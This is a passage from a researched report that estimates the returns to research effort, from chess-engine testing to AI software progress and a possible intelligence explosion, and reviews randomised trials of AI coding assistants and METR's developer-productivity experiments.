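A₁ and A₂ are the engine's efficiency on the two dates, and I is the number of tests per day. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency, so they could compare progress with the amount of testing over many periods. They looked for the values of λ, β and θ that made the whole sequence of measurements most likely, allowing for chance. They also allowed for occasional large jumps, because otherwise the events of 2020 could have distorted the estimates. Even so, when they simulated the engine's history with the fitted model, a jump as large as the real one was uncommon.

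The estimates are 0.476 for β (standard error 0.066) and 0.392 for λ (standard error 0.079). Dividing λ by β gives an r of about 0.825 (standard error 0.15). If testing had no effect on progress, data favouring an effect this strongly would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.004).

Doubling the number of tests makes progress about 1.31 times as fast (2^0.392). Doubling the rate of progress would take almost six times as many tests. If the number of tests stays twice as high, efficiency will eventually be about 1.77 times as high (2^0.825).

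The full effect of running more tests takes years to appear. Suppose efficiency is growing by 50 per cent a year when the number of tests doubles and then stays at the new level. The engine would be about 13 per cent more efficient after one year than it would have been without the extra tests, 39 per cent after five years and 52 per cent after ten.

The standard error puts r between about 0.53 and 1.12. At the bottom of that range, doubling the number of tests would eventually make the engine about 1.4 times as efficient, and at the top about 2.2 times. The data therefore can't show whether r is above or below 1, a threshold that matters for whether progress would accelerate if AI systems did their own research.

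### Why dividing growth rates gives 2.4

A much simpler way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

The shortcut works when effort and efficiency are both growing at steady rates. The effects of extra effort and past gains on the growth rate of efficiency must then cancel out, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio r = λ/β is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

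Stockfish had not reached that state. With r at 0.825, 23 per cent annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19 per cent annual growth in efficiency. The engine improved much faster because improvements were still easy to find with the testing available. Dividing the growth rates attributes all of the 55 per cent efficiency growth to the growth in testing, although much of it would have happened with a constant number of tests. If the number of tests had never changed, the engine would still have improved, and dividing by zero growth would make r infinite.

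### What the chess data leave open

The fit measures the effect of tests, and the number of tests depends on both people and computers. Developers run more tests when they have new ideas, but also when volunteers offer more computing and they can try small variations of old ideas. If doubling the number of developers doubled the number of tests, the estimates would apply to headcount unchanged. If the extra developers had to share the same computers and the number of tests rose by a factor of only 1.5, efficiency would eventually rise by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.77. Erdil and colleagues do not estimate how the number of tests depends on the number of developers, so their result is little direct evidence of how many skilled people the project needs.

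The count also leaves out work done outside Stockfish. Fishtest logged the developers' tests of the neural network, but not the work in computer shogi that produced the method. The largest single jump in the data therefore came partly from uncounted effort.

Progress may also affect the number of tests. Developers may run more tests when a promising idea appears, as they might have done with the neural network in 2020. Testing and progress would then rise together even if the extra tests contributed little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. If developers instead tested more when progress stalled, the estimate would be too low. Economists usually address this by finding something that changes effort for reasons unrelated to progress, such as a large donation of computers. Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable with enough data, and they warn that the problem could overturn their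 result.

Knowing the number of tests also improves predictions only slightly. The researchers fitted two models to the first 80 per cent of the data, one with testing and one without, and compared how well each predicted the rest. The remaining measurements were about 16 times more likely in total under the model with testing, which is less than 6 per cent more likely per measurement. The researchers chose the 80 per cent split so that the jump of 2020 fell in the first part. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly have shown which model happened to expect large jumps.

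The estimate of r is also inversely proportional to the number of Elo points an engine gains from twice the computing. If that number were 80 instead of 99, the same gains in strength would represent larger gains in efficiency, and r would rise from 0.825 to about 1.02. The right number depends on the length of the game, because engines usually gain fewer points from extra speed in longer games. Changing it would not affect λ, so doubling the number of tests would still speed up progress by about 31 per cent.

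### Four fields with one data point each

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four fields with much less data: the solvers for logical conditions (SAT solvers), the solvers for linear programs, computer vision, in which programs recognise what an image shows, and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. They measured effort by counting, in the research database OpenAlex, the people who had published papers on each subject. This count is a closer measure of the number of skilled people than the number of chess tests is. For efficiency, they had only an average growth rate over the whole period.

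| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval for r | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The law of motion has three unknown constants, so one growth rate cannot determine them. The researchers started with a very wide range of plausible values and narrowed it with the one growth rate they had. Before they used any data, their 90 per cent interval for r ran from about 0.03 to 37.5. The final intervals are much narrower, but the researchers cannot test whether the law of motion describes these fields with a single data point.

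The separate estimates of λ are a reason for caution. Their medians run from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress between 2.4 and 4.4 times as fast. Each researcher would then be more productive in a larger group, even though researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. The 90 per cent intervals for λ are so wide that they include values well below 1, so it makes more sense to treat the medians as a sign that the data are too limited to estimate λ precisely.

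SAT solvers are the only field whose whole interval for r is above 1, but their efficiency figure is the least reliable. The researchers started from the finding of Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that software had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware had doubled in speed every two years, or about a thousandfold in 20 years. Koch and colleagues measured a hardware gain of only about twentyfold for a linear-programming solver over a similar period. If hardware and software each sped up SAT solvers by that much, their efficiency doubled about every 4.6 years. Dividing growth rates would then give an r of about 1.8 instead of 4.17.

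The estimates for computer vision depend heavily on who is counted as a researcher. They include only authors whose papers concerned both computer vision and deep learning, the use of large neural networks. This group was small in 2012 and grew by roughly 90 per cent a year, according to the table. If a broader group of relevant researchers had grown by 20 per cent a year, dividing growth rates would give an r of about 5. A single growth rate isn't enough to determine which group is the right one to count.

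The measures of efficiency also differ. Vision researchers measure how much computing a program needs for training, while the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much practice a program needs. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the researchers say they give more weight to Stockfish because its data are the best.

### Researchers and the productivity of the US economy

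The best-known estimate of r for a whole economy is much lower. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared US productivity with the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by an average of 1.41 per cent a year and the estimated number of researchers by 5.15 per cent. Assuming that λ is 1, they estimated β at about 3.1 and r at about 0.32. With r at 0.32, doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise productivity by about 25 per cent.

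When Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data without fixing λ, they estimated r at about 0.25, which would put the eventual gain at about 19 per cent, but this fit could not rule out a λ of zero. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 100 artificial datasets. In six of them the estimated λ was negative, which would mean that extra researchers slowed progress. The estimate of r is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.06, only if one assumes that researchers speed up progress.

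The close match between the two series may hide a real effect of research. Bloom and colleagues' count of researchers may also hide it, because the count relies on male graduates' earnings, which are only a rough guide to what a researcher costs.

Bloom and colleagues knew that matching research effort with results is hard. They considered using the falling price of artificial light but dropped the case because the fall had come from research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all of it. They published only the cases in which they felt most confident.

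Other measures of effort also have problems. Spending can rise faster than real effort, because a field that expands quickly has to pay higher wages and may hire less productive people. Patent counts can change when patent law changes, even if research effort doesn't. Comparing how well the measures predict progress often doesn't settle which one to use, because none clearly predicts it better than a model that leaves out effort.

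### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates of r focus on AI, and most use the same methods. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, updated the figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. They counted published papers instead of authors, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. Their central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two fields include 1.

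Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which researchers had developed for recognising images. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.7-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. Giving computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, yields growth in effort of about 3.2-fold a year and an r of about 0.96. If staff doubled while computing stayed constant, r would be about a third as high, and efficiency would eventually rise by about 24 per cent.

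Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reached a similar estimate of r, about 1. They took both efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year, counting researchers and computing as effort. The result depends strongly on the rate of efficiency growth, and the other estimates they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for all stages of training. If effort still tripled each year, r would be about 0.37 at the lowest rate and 2.1 at the highest.

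Both of these estimates divide growth rates, the method that failed for Stockfish. That method is easier to defend for language models if their efficiency has grown steadily, as Cunningham and colleagues argue. Ho and Whitfill also assume steady growth but consider the evidence weak, and suggest that progress may have accelerated when companies began training models to reason at length. The sharp fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity since early 2026 makes steady growth harder to assume, although the fall partly reflects larger training runs. Research effort has probably accelerated too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

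Researchers disagree about whether these estimates are too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that computing grew rapidly throughout the period, so an estimate that credits all the gains to software research could be too high. However, most estimates cover only pretraining, and including improvements from later stages would raise r. If better data account for much of the gain, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests, counting only the researchers who design algorithms would leave out many of the people responsible.

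The newer studies also provide less independent evidence than you would expect from their number. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This range draws heavily on the 2024 estimates, adjusted by judgement for limited computing and for AI systems becoming more capable. Chan and colleagues take their range from Ho and Whitfill, and Ho also worked on the 2024 paper.

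More direct evidence on human effort comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000, but it would cost more if improvements become harder to find. Estimating r would require knowing how quickly the cost of each improvement rises as the gains accumulate.

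## Code-completion assistants in randomised trials

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much a tool helps programmers. Chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups differ in skill and motivation only by luck, whereas the firms that bought CASE tools had chosen them. Researchers ran several trials of AI coding tools between 2022 and 2024, mostly of code-completion assistants. Coding agents have since overtaken these assistants, so the results show how much programmers gain from suggestions while still writing the program themselves.

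### How the assistants work

GitHub Copilot, the best-known assistant, became generally available in June 2022. It used a language model trained on public code on GitHub. Its suggestions appear in grey text, and the programmer accepts one by pressing the Tab key or ignores it by typing on. A suggestion may complete a line or supply a whole function. Programmers can also describe what they want in a comment, such as "convert this date to local time", and the assistant suggests code for it.

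Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, summarise research that found programmers use code-completion suggestions in two ways. Sometimes they know what they want to write, and the assistant saves them time. At other times they are unsure how to proceed and use the suggestions to explore their options. In both cases they have to read each suggestion and judge whether it is right.

### A small web server in JavaScript

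*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the most widely cited trial, which ran in May and June 2022. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. They hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked each to write a simple web server, a program that answers requests for web pages, in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web as usual. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

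In each group, 35 people finished. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the group without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8 per cent, so the Copilot group worked about 2.3 times as fast. The sample was small, and the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from 21 to 89 per cent.

The task suited the tool unusually well. The server only had to turn a text request into a text response, and it never handled real network traffic. Participants started with a nearly empty project, precise instructions and 12 automatic tests that showed when they had finished. Simple web servers are also a common exercise, so Copilot's model had probably learned from many similar programs.

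In most professional work, developers change large programs that other people wrote, and they spend much of their time finding out what users need, understanding existing code and waiting for reviews. If writing code takes a sixth of a project, as Brooks estimated, making it 2.3 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.1 times as fast.

### Copilot at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers doing their ordinary jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, now in *Management Science*, combines trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt Copilot, and the researchers analysed the data afterwards.

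In September 2022, Microsoft emailed about half of some 1,700 developers an invitation to use Copilot. The company ended the trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the other group were asking for access. Accenture gave about 60 per cent of 320 developers access for five months in 2023, along with training. The manufacturer invited all of its roughly 3,000 developers within about six weeks but randomised the order, so the researchers could compare teams that already had access with teams still waiting.

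Many developers ignored the invitation. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the invited group completed 3.9 per cent more pull requests than the other group, but its share of developers using Copilot was on average only about 18 percentage points higher. If the invitation affected output only through Copilot, the gain per user was therefore about 22 per cent (3.9 divided by 0.18). For their main estimates, Cui and colleagues also gave more weight to the weeks when the gap in Copilot use was widest.

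Using Copilot raised the number of pull requests a developer completed each week by an estimated 26.08 per cent, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 per cent.

| Company | Developers analysed | Rise in pull requests | Standard error | 95% interval | Weight in combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% | 64% |
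| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% | 100% |

Only Microsoft's result is clearly different from zero. The manufacturer employed 62 per cent of the developers but contributes only 6 per cent of the combined estimate, because its teams differed in access to the assistant for just a few weeks. The large total number of developers therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Pull requests are also a noisy measure, since developers completed none in about 63 per cent of weeks at Microsoft and about 87 per cent at Accenture.

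The result also depends on some of the researchers' choices. Without the extra weight on the weeks with the widest gap, the combined estimate is 18.7 per cent with a standard error of 15.1, which is not clearly different from zero. Cui and colleagues left out an earlier Accenture trial, which the company had abandoned after laying off 42 per cent of the participants. Among those who remained, Copilot users completed an estimated 39 per cent fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including that trial lowers the weighted estimate to about 21 per cent.

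If the gain is about 26 per cent, a team would have to grow by roughly 35 to 40 per cent to match it, at the rates Gote and colleagues found in open-source projects. This comparison is rough because it treats pull requests and amounts of code as equivalent. The gain also applies only to people who use the tool, and about 30 to 40 per cent of the developers in these trials never tried it.

### Why newer developers gained more

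Only Microsoft's data included developers' seniority and time at the company. Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 39 per cent among developers who had joined more recently than the median, compared with 13 per cent among longer-serving staff. The pattern was similar by grade, with estimated increases of 40 per cent for junior developers and 7 per cent for senior ones.

By the end of the period, 82 per cent of newer staff had tried Copilot, compared with 72 per cent of longer-serving staff, and newer staff were more likely to keep using it. The trial did not test why, but a likely reason is that an assistant mostly supplies things that experienced developers already know, such as the name of a function or the usual way to read a file. Senior staff also tend to spend less time writing code, which leaves less for the tool to speed up.

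If this pattern is real, completion tools can partly make up for a lack of experience, and a shortage of experienced programmers matters less than a simple count would suggest. But the evidence for it is weak. Differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21 for time at the company and 0.13 for grade). Time at the company is also an imperfect measure of experience, since a recent recruit to Microsoft may have programmed elsewhere for 20 years. The researchers also counted people as users from the first time they tried Copilot, even if they later gave it up, which probably lowers the estimate for longer-serving staff.

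### Google's internal trial

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tested Google's own tools on 96 of its engineers in the summer of 2024. They wanted a more realistic task than writing a toy web server, so they gave each engineer ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar C++ code and asked them to add a service that recorded messages from a fictional product. Half could use three tools: code completion, a feature that adapts pasted code to the surrounding code, and a box for requesting changes in plain English.

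The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, about 16 per cent less than the 114 minutes the others took. By chance, the group with AI included more people who programmed at least five hours a day, who were faster anyway. After adjusting for this and for seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 per cent. This estimate is larger than the simple difference because they analysed the logarithm of time, which gives very long sessions less influence. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 40 per cent less time to 3 per cent more, so the trial does not rule out that AI saved no time.

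Senior engineers at Google seemed to gain slightly more from AI than junior ones, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.71). The pattern at Microsoft was the opposite, and the two trials leave open whether the tools help beginners or experts more.

### Pooling 14 studies

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, every later study of a broader group of developers has found a smaller gain than Peng and colleagues did. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomised. Some studies measured time and others commits or lines of code, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals.

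The pooled g was 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, a typical developer with AI would do better than about 63 per cent of developers without it. But results varied widely between studies, and an estimated 99 per cent of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. A study in a new setting could therefore plausibly find a g anywhere between about −0.6 and 1.3, a range that runs from a clear loss to a very large gain.

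The setting explained about a third of the differences between studies. The average g was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory figure is clearly above zero. The open-source studies include METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Studies with a lower risk of bias also found smaller effects on average (g = 0.08, against 0.50 for the rest), although this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

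Maier and colleagues concluded that laboratory experiments may overstate what companies can expect. That is probably right, but the way they measured effects exaggerates the contrast. They used g, which divides the effect by the standard deviation, and output varies so widely in real jobs that g is small even when the percentage gain is substantial. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week with a standard deviation of 1.49, so a 26 per cent rise would be a g of only about 0.15. Maier and colleagues also used commits for the trials at Microsoft and Accenture, and commits rose by less than pull requests.

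They also found that the pooled effect barely changed as they added studies from 2022 to 2025, and suggested that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. The studies are a poor test of that idea, because at least half of them used tools built on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Codex, an early OpenAI coding model.

### Whether faster work means worse code

Developers could be finishing sooner by accepting code that someone else will later struggle to change. Peng and colleagues checked only whether the code passed the tests, so their trial cannot show whether this happened. Cui and colleagues measured quality indirectly, with mixed results. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10 per cent. At Accenture, developers using Copilot compiled their code nearly twice as often, but the share of successful attempts fell by about 17 per cent, perhaps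 because they were compiling to check suggestions they had accepted.

Borg and colleagues tested how using AI to write code affects the developers who later work on it, in a two-phase experiment between October 2024 and January 2025. Of the 151 participants, 95 per cent were professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small recipe-finding web application, about half of them with AI tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT. In the second phase, another 75 people each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. If AI had made the code harder to understand, the people extending it should have taken longer.

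People who inherited code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). On an automatic 1-to-10 measure of how easy code is to maintain, the two groups' code averaged 8.49 and 8.44 respectively. Automatic tests covered about 70 per cent of the code in both groups.

The experiment was too small to rule out moderate harm. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17 per cent chance of detecting a small one. The interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for people who inherited the AI-assisted code. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers had to replace many recorded times with people's own estimates.

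The first phase gives weaker evidence about speed. The median time was 30.7 per cent shorter with AI, but the researchers gave the tools to people who already liked working with AI instead of assigning them at random. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

Some possible drawbacks would also not show up in a single change to a small program. Four participants using AI added more than 2,000 lines each, and one added 10,788, while nobody without AI added more than 660. Much of the extra material was comments, tests and a styling library, but someone would still have to maintain it. Borg and colleagues also describe a study by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. These projects produced code faster after adopting it, but the code became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checks.

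## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers

The trials of code-completion assistants either gave programmers an artificial exercise or counted pull requests, which a developer can split into smaller ones without doing more work. In early 2025 the research organisation METR tried to avoid both problems by timing experienced developers on tasks they already wanted to do. The developers took longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR started a second trial that August, but by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Both trials measured how quickly people change code, not how efficiently the finished software runs.

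### Real tasks and a coin toss

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had about 1.1 million lines of code. The average developer had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it.

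Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as fixing an error or adding a feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. The developers reported how long each task took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

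METR randomized tasks instead of developers, so most developers worked both with and without AI, and differences in skill between them mattered less than in earlier trials. The developers defined each task before it was randomized, so splitting the work into more pull requests could not make them look faster.

Most developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor completes code as a programmer types and has an agent that can search a project, edit several files and run commands. Developers used the agent on 55 per cent of the tasks that allowed AI, so the trial tested early coding agents as well as code completion.

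### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took about 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

The simple difference between the averages was larger, at 34 per cent, but the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation:

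log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not. The forecast is the developer's estimate of how long the task would take without AI, so the equation compares tasks that developers expected to take equally long. The estimate of b is about 0.17, and e^0.17 is about 1.19, so tasks took about 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI.

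Tasks took the developers about 19 per cent longer with AI. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after finishing, they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20 per cent. The researchers also asked outside experts for forecasts. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent.

The developers misjudged the overall size of AI's effect, but their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They also had some idea of where AI would help most, because it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

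Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not explain this mistake. One possible reason is that people judge time partly by effort. Some developers said that working with AI felt easier, and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the trial. The result fits the wider literature, where studies based on developers' impressions find gains more often than studies based on measurements.

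### Which explanations the data support

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed, six probably did not, and the evidence on the other ten was unclear. They warn that the trial was too small to test each one reliably.

The developers' optimism was one of the five reasons. They could always choose to work without AI, so it should not have slowed them down unless they misjudged when to use it. The other four reasons concern how well the tools suited the projects. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew well. They reported that it did worse in large, complicated code. It was also unreliable, and they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the changes it produced. Finally, it lacked information that nobody had written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case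 of compatibility with older versions.

In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up the output took about 9 per cent of their time and waiting about 4 per cent. In Amdahl's law, a tool speeds up one part of the work and leaves the rest unchanged. Here the tool also added work, which is how it could make the whole task slower.

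Much of that checking was necessary. When METR (2025) had an AI agent do a small set of the trial's tasks by itself, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review. The tests did not cover everything the projects' maintainers required.

A more favourable explanation is that developers did more work when they had AI. They wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and the extra lines may be padding. This explanation also predicts that developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks would be slowed down more than the others, but they were slowed down less.

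The researchers found little sign that the slowdown came from errors in the experiment. Developers used AI on only three of the 54 recorded tasks on which they had agreed not to use it. Where recordings were available, the slowdown was 25 per cent based on the recordings and 24 per cent based on developers' reported times. Among developers who finished all the tasks they had committed to, it was 21 per cent.

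### How far the result applies

The most obvious criticism of the trial is its small sample of 16 developers. The main interval describes the uncertainty for these particular developers, and one method that also allowed for chance in who took part gave a somewhat wider interval. Since the main interval starts at a slowdown of only 2 per cent, the trial is better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown. About a quarter of the developers were faster with AI.

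Another criticism is that the developers had too little practice with AI coding tools. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44 per cent had used Cursor. One participant, who works on Google's Chrome browser, wrote on domenic.me that company policy had ruled out most leading AI coding tools at work, so weekend projects were the only chance to try them.

The trial's data give this criticism only limited support. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The only developer known at first to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25 per cent faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported more than 100 hours. Together, the two were about as fast with AI as without it, but two people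 are too few to show whether long practice helps.

The third criticism is that these developers knew their projects unusually well. This limits where the result applies, but does not make it wrong. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that AI could substantially speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial at Microsoft is weak evidence for this, since newer staff there seemed to gain more from Copilot. The tools of early 2025 could supply general programming knowledge but could not replace five years of experience with one large program. A project short of people with that experience would probably have gained little from the tools.

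### The second trial

METR repeated the experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. METR paid the developers $50 an hour.

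| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18 per cent cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Neither group's result in the second trial is clearly different from zero. The change among returning developers is still striking, because their confidence interval barely overlaps with that of the first trial. However, the first trial's result covers all 16 original developers, and only ten of them returned. Those who stayed away may have gained the most from AI.

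The averages also hide differences between tasks and between developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across the whole sample, 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most.

### Developers who would not work without AI

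METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared doing too much without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

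Another participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that, and eight others that take two hours each without AI and 5 per cent less time with it. If the developer submits only the eight, the measured saving is 5 per cent. All ten tasks would take 56 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of about two thirds.

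Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people give up on the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

The lower pay probably led to more refusals. A developer who would do 20 hours of tedious work for $150 an hour may refuse to do it for $50. The researchers think higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but they cannot separate that effect from the effect of lower pay.

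Coding agents also made it harder to record how long each task took, because a developer could start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finished. Developers also reported that the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation, sometimes differed depending on whether they had AI, which task times alone don't measure.

METR concluded that AI had probably sped up these developers by more than the trial showed, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much. The missing developers and tasks were a minority, which limits the error, but the missing developers probably included the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for judging what the tools can do.

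### Why better tools are harder to test

A randomised trial of a tool needs people who will work with or without it, as assigned. Almost anyone will agree to this if the tool makes little difference. Once it saves most of the work on some tasks, the people who gain most are the first to refuse, leaving those who gain least. The measured gain can therefore stay small while the true gain grows. Microsoft had faced a mild form of this problem in 2023, when it ended its Copilot trial early because developers without the tool were asking for it.

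The refusals to work without AI in the second trial are consistent with a large speed-up, but they can't be used to measure one, because developers may like a tool that doesn't make them faster. Most of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average.

Each of METR's ideas for fixing the design has a drawback. Higher pay and shorter experiments would attract more participants but cost more. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would put off even more developers and make effects harder to detect. Giving everyone the same fixed task would bring back the artificial exercises of earlier trials.

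When hardly any skilled programmers work without AI, researchers can no longer observe what the same number of people would produce without it. This also makes it harder to separate the effect of better tools on software progress from the effect of having more programmers.

### Faster on which tasks?

Developers who have AI also choose different work, so a single speed-up figure can mean several things. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

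A day's work from before AI would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33 per cent. A day's work done with AI would have taken 12 hours without it instead of eight, a gain of 50 per cent. The gain in value lies between the two, at 41 per cent if value is the square root of the product of the numbers of documents and pull requests. The gap between the first two gains widens as tools improve. If AI made pull requests five times as fast to write, the three gains would be 67, 200 and 124 per cent.

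The tasks missing from the second trial may include some that people would do only with AI, such as a job that takes two hours with AI but isn't worth the 20 hours it would take by hand. Leaving such tasks out understates how much AI speeds up the work people now choose, but including them would overstate how much more value people produce.

### METR's estimates without a control group

As trials have become impractical, METR has tried other methods. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand, and METR compared this with the time each person had spent. By this measure, the seven worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. The person with the largest time saving usually ran more than two agents at once, which suggests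 that trials in which developers do one task at a time may miss part of the benefit.

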